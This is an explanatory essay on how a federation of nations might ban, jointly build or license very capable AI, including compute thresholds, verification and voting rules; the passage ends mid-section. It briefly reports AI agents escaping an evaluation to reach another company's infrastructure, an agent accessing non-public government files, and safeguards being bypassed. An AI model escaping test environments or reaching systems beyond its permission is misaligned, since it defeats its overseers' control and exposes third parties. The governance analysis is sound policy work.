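# How a federation of nations could decide whether to build very capable AI

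## What the federation has to decide, and what exists today

A federation of nations for artificial intelligence would be a union of countries that have given a central authority the power to make binding decisions about AI. The authority could permit the development of a system, refuse it, or later withdraw its permission, and every member state would have to comply, including those that voted against the decision. No such federation exists, but people have begun to argue for parts of one because of what they expect from very capable AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best people in almost every field.

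These definitions are of little use to an inspector, because nobody can check whether a system does "most intellectual work" until it exists, and by then the decision to build it has already been made. So an authority needs a trigger, a measurable property that makes permission necessary, and has to base it on how developers build these systems.

### How developers build it

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its day. It starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer runs trillions of words of text through it, along with images and computer code, and after each batch adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next piece of data a little better. This takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can design or manufacture. Engineers measure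 the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP. For a standard network, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, so training a network with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An authority can count chips, inspect data centres and limit the FLOP used in a training run.

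The developer then trains the model further, rewarding it for good answers, solved problems and finished tasks. Next, testers probe what it can do. Testing is itself risky. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts this and several similar incidents, all of which happened before the systems reached customers. An authority that examines a model only just before release would have been too late for all of these incidents. It would also have lost most of its power over the model, because a finished model is a file of parameters, called "weights", that nobody can recall once it has left the developer's control.

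The high cost of frontier training helps the authority for now. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. It also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry out frontier training. CFG uses these figures to urge Europe to hurry, but they also mean that a regulator has few builders to watch, at least at the frontier. However, reaching any fixed level of ability tends to take less compute as methods improve, so a limit set in FLOP that catches every dangerous run this year may miss some later.

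### Why one country's choice concerns the others

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Government reviewers later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data. Australia had no vote on whether OpenAI, an American company, should run the test in which this happened.

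Countries can lose the benefits of AI built abroad and still be exposed to its accidents. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days, as Biometric Update also reports.

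A little algebra shows why this matters. Say a project would bring a total gain $G$ to the world and carries a probability $p$ of an accident with total harm $H$. The world as a whole comes out ahead, on average, if $G > pH$, that is, if $p < G/H$. The builder's country keeps a share $s$ of the gain and suffers a share $h$ of the harm, so it comes out ahead if $sG > phH$, or

$$p < \frac{s}{h}\cdot\frac{G}{H}.$$

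If the builder's country keeps 60% of the gain and would suffer 10% of the harm, it will accept a risk six times as high as the world should. (The percentages are invented; only their ratio matters.) The mismatch remains even if a catastrophe would kill everyone. The country would lose everything, but a government that counts only its own citizens would count a small fraction of the dead.

The inequality reverses when most of the benefit goes to other countries, as with a medical discovery that anyone may copy. Then $s$ is less than $h$, and a country acting alone builds too little. This is a standard economic argument for paying jointly. A federation could therefore have reason both to stop its members from building and to build something itself.

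A national ban stops only the developers in that country. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, argues that domestic rules alone are ineffective, partly because no country has a monopoly on AI development. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a government may be unable to protect its own people from risks that cross borders unless it cooperates with others. These arguments establish a need for some cooperation, but not yet for a central authority with the power to forbid development.

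### The questions, in the order in which they come up

Suppose the federation exists, and a company or a member state wants to build very capable AI. The authority first has to choose the form of control, since the rest depends on it. It could ban the work, or halt it until a set date or until stated conditions are met (a moratorium). It could move the work into a joint project that several governments own and oversee. Or it could let companies go ahead under licences, which permit specified pieces of development on conditions and which the authority can suspend or withdraw. The federation then has to decide how many votes each member has, what majority an approval takes, and who can restrain the authority itself. The voting rule can decide the outcome, because one worried country can block the work if everyone must agree before it starts, and one enthusiastic country can keep it going if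 everyone must agree before it stops.

Most of the delegates who cast these votes will not know how to judge a neural network, so they need advice, but many of the people who know most about the risk work for the developers. The hardest part is deciding how much risk to accept, which even a perfect estimate would not settle. If experts tell a council that a training run carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, whether that is too much depends on what the benefit is worth and to whom. The federation has to write its answer down as an acceptance criterion, a rule that sets how much risk may be taken for how much benefit.

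The authority can only then deal with an actual application. It can give permission in stages, with hold points at which work stops until the authority allows it to continue. At each hold point it can demand a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Refusal is simplest before work starts and much harder once the developer has spent the money. Finally, for the decision to hold, members need verification, meaning some way to check that the others comply, and the federation needs a policy towards countries that never joined.

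In practice, the federation will have to revisit earlier decisions as it works through later ones. For example, if it finds that it cannot detect a secret training run, it has to reconsider a ban, because only the honest members would obey it.

### The nearest existing bodies

No institution today has the power to permit or forbid very capable AI on behalf of a group of nations. The European Union comes closest, because its 27 members already accept binding law from common institutions. The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer large models in Europe, but it doesn't require them to get a licence before they start training.

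The EU also builds AI. In February 2026 the European Commission, its executive, opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model, which anyone may download and run, in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared network of public supercomputers, for one year, according to Teleborsa's *Domyn selezionata dalla Commissione Europea per guidare l'iniziativa europea* (2026). That network includes JUPITER, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world. Its second exascale machine (one that can do a billion billion operations a second) is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC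 supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn also has 5,760 recent Nvidia chips. The French company Mistral, which did not win, bought 13,800 with a single round of debt, if the figures in *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, are right.

This is not very close to the decision that a federation would face. The Commission compared the 400 billion parameters with the scale of the world's most advanced systems, but a parameter count measures size and reveals little about ability. aicentral describes the planned model as a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token, so the training run may be much smaller than the 400 billion figure suggests. The Commission's announcement covers languages, infrastructure and talent, but does not estimate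 risk. The Commission acted out of fear of dependence. Clubic gives the example of hospitals, courts and ministries that run on foreign models, which have little room for manoeuvre when a foreign government sets the conditions of access.

EUROPA still illustrates a conflict of interest that a central authority could easily drift into, since the Commission enforces the AI Act and also wants its chosen consortium to succeed. There is only one winner, and aicentral points out that the strategy has no fallback if that winner fails, which makes it harder for officials to halt the project over a safety worry. The promise of open source adds another problem, because nobody can withdraw access to the weights once they are published. This hardly matters for a middling model, and openness benefits small countries and small languages, but for very capable AI it would remove the authority's last means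 of correcting a mistake.

France, Germany and the Commission have planned a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative that is closer to a joint project and was to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG welcomed the plan and suggested bringing in Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

The United Nations has far less power over AI than the EU, though it has far more members. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities there, IISD reports, and a UN scientific panel presented its findings. The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs. The Dialogue cannot authorise or forbid anything. It will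 next meet in New York in May 2027.

UN members disagree even about the UN's role as a host for talks. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 on 25 November 2026, over objections from the United States and the European Union, to approve a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI. With members this divided over hosting talks, a UN body with a power of refusal is a long way off.

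Some governments want more control of frontier AI. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in full. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including two from Finland and the President of the European Commission. Press reports often say 22 countries. By the next day the count was 21 countries plus the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

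The signatories declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but the text doesn't bind them to anything and sets no deadline, threshold or penalty. They "call for" companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. This institution would set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits, perhaps in a way he did not intend, because the agency inspects nuclear sites but national governments license the reactors.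 So even if the signatories got everything they asked for, the new body would call a meeting at the point where a federation's central authority would make a decision.

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Domyn, signed at first but agreed on no shared limits for risk. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has since argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would give the text some force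 if enough large markets adopted this requirement.

Some doubt that the missing authority should be created. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that only a distributed network of institutions can keep up with the pace of AI, and advises against consolidating them. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objects that a world agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and says governments could act at once by enforcing existing laws with prison terms or fines in the billions (quoted in cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Both are right about speed, and the record of 2026 supports Spielkamp's point that the declarations impose few obligations. But a network of standard-setters cannot refuse permission for a training run, and punishment after the fact works only if, after the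 harm, the courts still function and the company can still pay.

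## Choosing between a ban, a joint project and licensed development

Published plans for controlling very capable AI include a fourth option besides a ban, a joint project and licensing, in which companies keep doing the work but their ownership is spread around the world. Proponents of these plans broadly agree that the danger is serious, but disagree about whether anyone could build such a system safely in the near future and which countries would accept which arrangement. Nobody wrote the plans for a federation, so each needs some adapting.

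### A ban until the problem is solved

The most detailed proposal for a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join over time. The two countries, possibly with a few other powerful states, would form the coalition's Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work.

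The agreement would forbid any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could use up to $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further. These limits are low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025 and took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues leave a wide margin because they treat computation only as a stand-in for ability.

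The limit on chips follows from the limit on training runs. Within 120 days, member states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second at full speed. They would need a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would be of little use.

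This only works while training methods stay as they are, which is why the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, a run at the limit would therefore achieve what takes

$$10^{24} \times 3^t$$

FLOP today. After four years that is about $8 \times 10^{25}$, and only about 30 models had passed even $10^{25}$ by 2025. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold saving. So the agreement would ban or closely control work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training across scattered chips, and on better AI chips. Applied work, for example on medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The drafters call research restrictions "normally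 a bad idea" but see no way to do without them here.

The coalition would check compliance by tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over many years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* lists a review conference every three years and a right to leave with 12 months' notice. During the notice period, the other countries may make sure that the departing country doesn't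 keep the means to build superintelligence.

One objection to a halt lasting decades is that AI systems might soon do alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Each extra year would then deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be good enough to solve the alignment problem, and that an AGI that could solve it may already be dangerous. They admit that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Their uncertainty is a better reason to keep open the option of a halt lasting decades than to promise one.

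The other objection is political. The drafters acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, but this is more a hope than an argument. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they might gain perhaps a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a federation that contained neither country would gain no time, because the leading developers would all be outside it.

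### One project with a monopoly

Giving one joint project a monopoly means banning all the others. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only AGI project in the world. Its staff would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and a global cap would limit everyone else's computation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which MIRI's team later chose too. This was already strict in 2023, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, took more than ten times as much.

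MAGIC would start with models of about GPT-4's ability rather than the most powerful system it could build. Its researchers would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose limits they can establish. They would first try to match existing abilities with a system they could prove safe, and only then slowly make it more capable. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific results, such as extensions of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC could share these with all member states at almost no extra cost.

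The proposal has several acknowledged weaknesses. A single secretive laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, so the proposal leaves room for a network of fewer than ten. Methods for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could leak, and outsiders could then apply them to the largest models. Wide membership makes the moratorium more effective but the secrets harder to keep, so the proposal would open the moratorium to many countries but the research to few people. It does not settle how governments would come to agree to any of this.

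The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would also have a monopoly, but its purpose is to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the proposal as a work in progress, with details that are probably wrong. The original Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation in Washington that built a worldwide satellite network. According to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), member countries held shares in it, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Intelsat bought work from private companies. The United States dominated it at first, and other members gained power later.

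MacAskill borrows the shares, the contracts with companies and the small founding group, which can agree faster than the whole world. He makes the first treaty temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could become a member. Countries would receive votes according to their investment, with 52% going to the United States.

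The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval for any run outside it above $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the other two plans. They would also have to let the project check that their models were not learning to automate AI research.

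The plan reserves 10% of the shares for non-member countries that don't train above the threshold without permission and don't attack members. Half of these shares would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. These countries could also buy restricted access to the project's models at a low price and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the conditions would lose all of these benefits. This is useful for a federation because it gives outsiders a reason to hold back without giving them a vote.

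The plan would speed up the very thing that worries people. Forethought accepts this, on the grounds that an earlier AGI is a price worth paying if its developer has a big enough lead to slow down or stop at dangerous moments. The size of the lead can be roughly estimated. Suppose rivals raise their spending by a factor of 3.5 each year, which is the growth in cost that the Centre for Future Generations gives, and that only spending matters. They would match a run $k$ times larger than their own after

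$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 3.5}$$

years, or ten to eleven months for $k = 3$ and 22 months for $k = 10$. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, so this might be enough. But the project gets its lead by arriving early. If it spent the whole lead on a pause, it would move on at about the time when others would have reached the same point anyway. The world would gain extra time only if the ban on outside training and the restrictions on chips also slowed the rivals down.

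### Would a joint project know any more than a company?

Scher and colleagues reject both licences and joint projects as substitutes for a halt because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A government takeover of a laboratory would not by itself teach its engineers anything new. If their method is unsafe, exempting a project from the halt would only allow people to use that method legally there and nowhere else.

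MAGIC's promise to stop is a partial answer. A company that stops may lose the market to a competitor, whereas a monopoly can wait without losing its place. A monopoly also makes fewer attempts. If $n$ developers each build a system with an independent chance $q$ of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If we set $q$ at 10% for illustration, five developers who fail independently run a combined risk of 41%, while a single project runs a risk of 10%. A single project could therefore be safer even if no one knows how to build the AI safely. But if all five developers use the same flawed method, they will tend to fail together, and most of this advantage disappears. MIRI's team would still consider a 10% risk far too high.

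The promise also depends on who decides what counts as proof. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that safer designs work. A project's staff would be judging their own work, on behalf of governments that had already paid for it, so a federation that chose this form would need somebody outside the project to decide. The objection applies more strongly to Intelsat for AGI, which would begin by enlarging the training runs, with no requirement to find a safer design first, although its contractors would follow a scaling policy that shareholders agreed by a two-thirds majority.

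MIRI's team and MAGIC's designers disagree less than they seem to, since MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the ban include a globally monitored project. They differ over when the laboratory should open. MAGIC's designers would open it now and hope to find a safe method there, while MIRI's team wants the method first.

### A joint project without a monopoly

Europe's own proposal for a joint project is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* gives a blueprint. The first members would be the EU countries, their close partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The project would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. By comparison, the EU invests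 at most €400 million in computing for each of its "AI Factories", which support start-ups and academics. That is enough for about 5,000 advanced chips.

Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. A board of member representatives would keep final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing systems. The project would legally be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can bring in private partners.

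A CERN for AI would not fully control AI development because, as Bostrom points out, it would not remove competing companies or take away any country's reason to run its own project. It would also have trouble keeping secrets with staff from many countries, and it might be too slow to compete. The Centre for Future Generations responds to the last point that DeepSeek reached the front of the field with modest resources, so the richest developer need not win, and that research into reliability could still shape what everyone else builds.

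That may be true, but it is an argument for influence rather than control. The laboratory's members could refuse to train a dangerous model there, but they would have no say over whether others trained it elsewhere. The laboratory's mandate is also divided. Its designers want it to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" and to be ready, later, to push the limits of the most advanced systems responsibly. A central authority might best use the laboratory as a source of people who have trained large models and don't work for an applicant.

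### Licensed companies

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, demands that companies get one licence before they develop an advanced system and another before they release it. The first licence looks more important for very capable AI after the accidents during testing in 2026.

Licensing lets several developers keep working. Forethought argues that this helps innovation and makes abuse of power less likely, but that companies race each other and tend to protect their models less well than governments would. The authority could address part of the problem by issuing fewer licences. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a government bans unlicensed development and issues a single licence.

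MIRI's objection about ignorance applies to licensing too. If nobody knows how to build the system safely, neither does the official who reads the application. But the official can put the burden of proof on the applicant and refuse a licence to any company that cannot show its system is safe. As long as no company can, licensing amounts to a ban. That ban would end once a company could show its system was safe, so nobody would have to decide in advance how long it should last. The main weakness is that the authority might give in to pressure, since it would have to turn down every applicant, perhaps for years, while each argued that its own case was the exception. A treaty that forbids the work outright spares officials most or all of these arguments.

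Bostrom also expects ordinary rule-making to fall behind if AI begins to improve very quickly, and compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement rather than a rulebook. He proposes putting government representatives inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously. An authority could make either a condition of a licence, provided it had enough competent people for the job.

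Whichever form it chooses, a federation will probably have to learn to license training runs. MIRI's agreement requires approval for runs between its two thresholds. Hausenloy and colleagues want mandatory oversight for a range of runs below the level they would prohibit, and Intelsat for AGI would approve or refuse runs that its members conduct outside the joint project.

### Companies with owners everywhere

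Bostrom's open global investment model builds on existing arrangements. One or more companies develop AGI under the rules of a host country, and people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or many. If there are many, development remains dispersed, and a competitor may build something harmful that another company declined to build.

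The company could partly separate voting rights from rights to profits. In one illustration, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may hold shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. A single country might hold up to 20%. The host country would promise not to nationalise the company, and the company could place data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

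Bostrom thinks the arrangement is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. If a country with a fraction $f$ of the world's population shares control equally among its citizens and gives nothing to anyone else, the coefficient is $1 - f$. For the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, that is about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal. But by the same formula, a federation's joint project with equal stakes is more equal than open investment if its members have more than about 10% of the world's population. The EU alone, with less than 6%, would fall short.

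Rival powers could still build their own systems, especially if they feared that the host would stop selling them the best ones. Bostrom concedes this but argues that they would have even more reason to do so under an American government project or a closely held company. As shareholders, they would at least profit from the leader's success and have some say in what it did. He also argues that this arrangement can start immediately, while a treaty might take years.

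Bostrom's model could make it harder for a central authority to halt AI development. He wants influential people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist if a government tries to seize the company. They would also lose money if an authority halted its training runs, so they would probably resist that too. Bostrom would presumably reply that the host keeps the legal power to block a product or shut down development until the company meets safety standards. It does, but that power is harder to use when pension funds around the world oppose it. Bostrom himself says that ownership is only part of what is needed and that governments have to supply the rules. A federation could therefore combine his model with licences, but it would have to protect licensing decisions from shareholder pressure.

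### What each form needs

A federation's membership limits its options even before the technical questions are settled. A federation that includes the United States and China could enforce a ban or a monopoly. A smaller one can license what companies do on its territory and sell in its market, and can build its own laboratory, but it can't stop the leading developers. The table lists the conditions each option depends on.

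| Form of control | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ban (MIRI's agreement) | The United States and China both take part, inspectors can find hidden chips and research, and the danger justifies giving up the benefits for years or decades | Honest members stop while others continue, or everyone pays for a delay that was longer than necessary |
| Exclusive project that puts safety first (MAGIC) | Other countries accept the moratorium, the project keeps its secrets, and it really stops when it has no proof of safety | One official laboratory takes the risk that the moratorium was supposed to prevent |
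| Exclusive project that builds superintelligence (Intelsat for AGI) | Larger training runs produce a real lead, the members use it to slow down, and outsiders prefer the benefits to a race | AGI arrives sooner and no more safely |
| Joint project without a monopoly (CERN for AI) | Research on reliability influences other developers, and competitiveness doesn't crowd out caution | The world has one more developer in the race |
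| Licensed companies | Officials can judge the evidence, or are willing to refuse everybody when there is none | Licences make unsafe work look safe |
| Open global investment | The host country's rules are strict enough, and shareholders don't prevent it from enforcing them | Many more people have a financial interest in carrying on |

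## Dividing votes and limiting the central authority

Whichever form of control the federation chooses, its members will sometimes disagree about whether a piece of work is safe. The voting rule determines how many of them have to be wrong before the federation makes a mistake. The members also have to protect themselves from the authority they create, because if it controls the first very capable AI, it may no longer need their consent.

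### When one optimist is enough

When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful acts happen too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. One example it gives is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, partly for the hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported them if Austin had not.

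In their model, $N$ parties each estimate what a project is worth to the world, with some random error, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, and each party independently has a chance $p$ of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but only the highest one matters, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

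Suppose a federation has nine members, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project as safe. If any member may go ahead alone, the project happens $1 - 0.9^9 = 61\%$ of the time. If it takes $k$ votes, the chance falls to

$$\sum_{i=k}^{9} \binom{9}{i}\, 0.1^i \times 0.9^{9-i},$$

which is about 0.09% for a simple majority of five and 0.006% for six votes.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. If each of nine members independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, a unanimity rule blocks the project 61% of the time, while a rule requiring six votes blocks it only 0.8% of the time.

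### When everyone reads the same report

Those tiny error rates depend on the members making their mistakes independently, and delegates who vote on AI probably won't. Most of them will read the same evaluations, often of tests that the developer itself ran. Suppose that half the time all nine rely on a single report, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and otherwise they judge independently. A simple majority then approves a harmful project about

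$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 0.09\% \approx 5\%$$

of the time, more than 50 times as often as before. The table compares four voting rules under both assumptions.

| Votes needed out of nine | Harmful project goes ahead (independent) | Good project fails (independent) | Harmful project goes ahead (shared report half the time) | Good project fails (shared report half the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
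| One | 61% | one in a billion | 36% | 5% |
| Five | 0.09% | 0.09% | 5.04% | 5.04% |
| Six | 0.006% | 0.8% | 5.003% | 5.4% |
| Nine | one in a billion | 61% | 5% | 36% |

When members all rely on the same report, requiring more votes barely reduces the chance of approving a harmful project. Commissioning a second, independent report and rejecting the project unless both were favourable would help far more. If the second report also had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of approving a harmful project would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, although good projects would be rejected more often.

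In this example, a split vote is also better evidence of safety than a unanimous one. A vote of six to three in favor can only happen when members judge independently, and it is 729 times as likely for a good project as for a harmful one. A unanimous yes is only about 13 times as likely, because the members may all have believed the same report. The example exaggerates this difference, because real delegates always rely on some of the same evidence, but a council should probably find out why a vote was unanimous before it treats the result as reassuring.

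Adding members to a vote doesn't correct for misleading evidence that they all share. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. It may therefore be impossible for a jury of any size to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, a federation that wanted to be 99.9% sure of a system's safety could not reach that confidence by voting on shared evidence that is misleading 1% of the time.

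Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find a similar limit when voters have different evidence but make related mistakes. If each voter is right with probability $a$, and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a common factor links their judgements, even an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

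where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured $\rho$ by having 28 language models accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. For pairs of openly available models from different families it averaged about 0.6. With $\rho = 0.6$ and voters who are each right 90% of the time, the limit is 4.9%. Ministers are not language models, so this is only an illustration, but they do share advisers and newspapers.

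### Choosing the number of votes

The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Li and Hai choose the threshold that minimises

$$P(\text{reject a good project}) + \kappa \, P(\text{accept a harmful one}).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the loss from accepting a harmful project divided by the loss from rejecting a good one, multiplied by the odds that a proposed project is harmful. In the nine-member example with independent errors, requiring five votes is best if $\kappa$ is between 1/9 and 9, six if it is between 9 and 729, and seven if it is between 729 and about 59,000. Requiring unanimity is best only if $\kappa$ is above 4.8 million. For a training run that might kill a large part of humanity, requiring seven or even eight votes could therefore make sense.

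In Li and Hai's experiment, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. So a federation could get most of the benefit by first agreeing how much worse one mistake is than the other, which is a political question.

It also matters whether members vote to continue a project or to stop it. Suppose a licensed project turns out to be dangerous, and each of nine members has an independent 10% chance of missing this. If stopping the project takes six votes, it continues when at least four members miss the danger, which has a 0.8% chance of happening. If the licence instead expires unless six members vote to renew it, the project continues only when at least six miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.006%, about 130 times lower.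 However, good projects would sometimes lose their licences. If members wrongly rejected a good project at the same 10% rate, with independent errors each time, it would have a 15% chance of losing at least one of 20 renewal votes. I would still choose expiring licences for very capable AI, since a developer that loses a vote by mistake can apply again.

### When acting alone does good

Not everybody accepts that the curse is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support them. Many advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. One example Bostrom and colleagues give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may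 remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the model but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. By his reasoning, a federation could let individual members approve small experiments whose dangers later checks would catch, and save the strict rule for steps it can't undo.

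### Who votes, and with what weight

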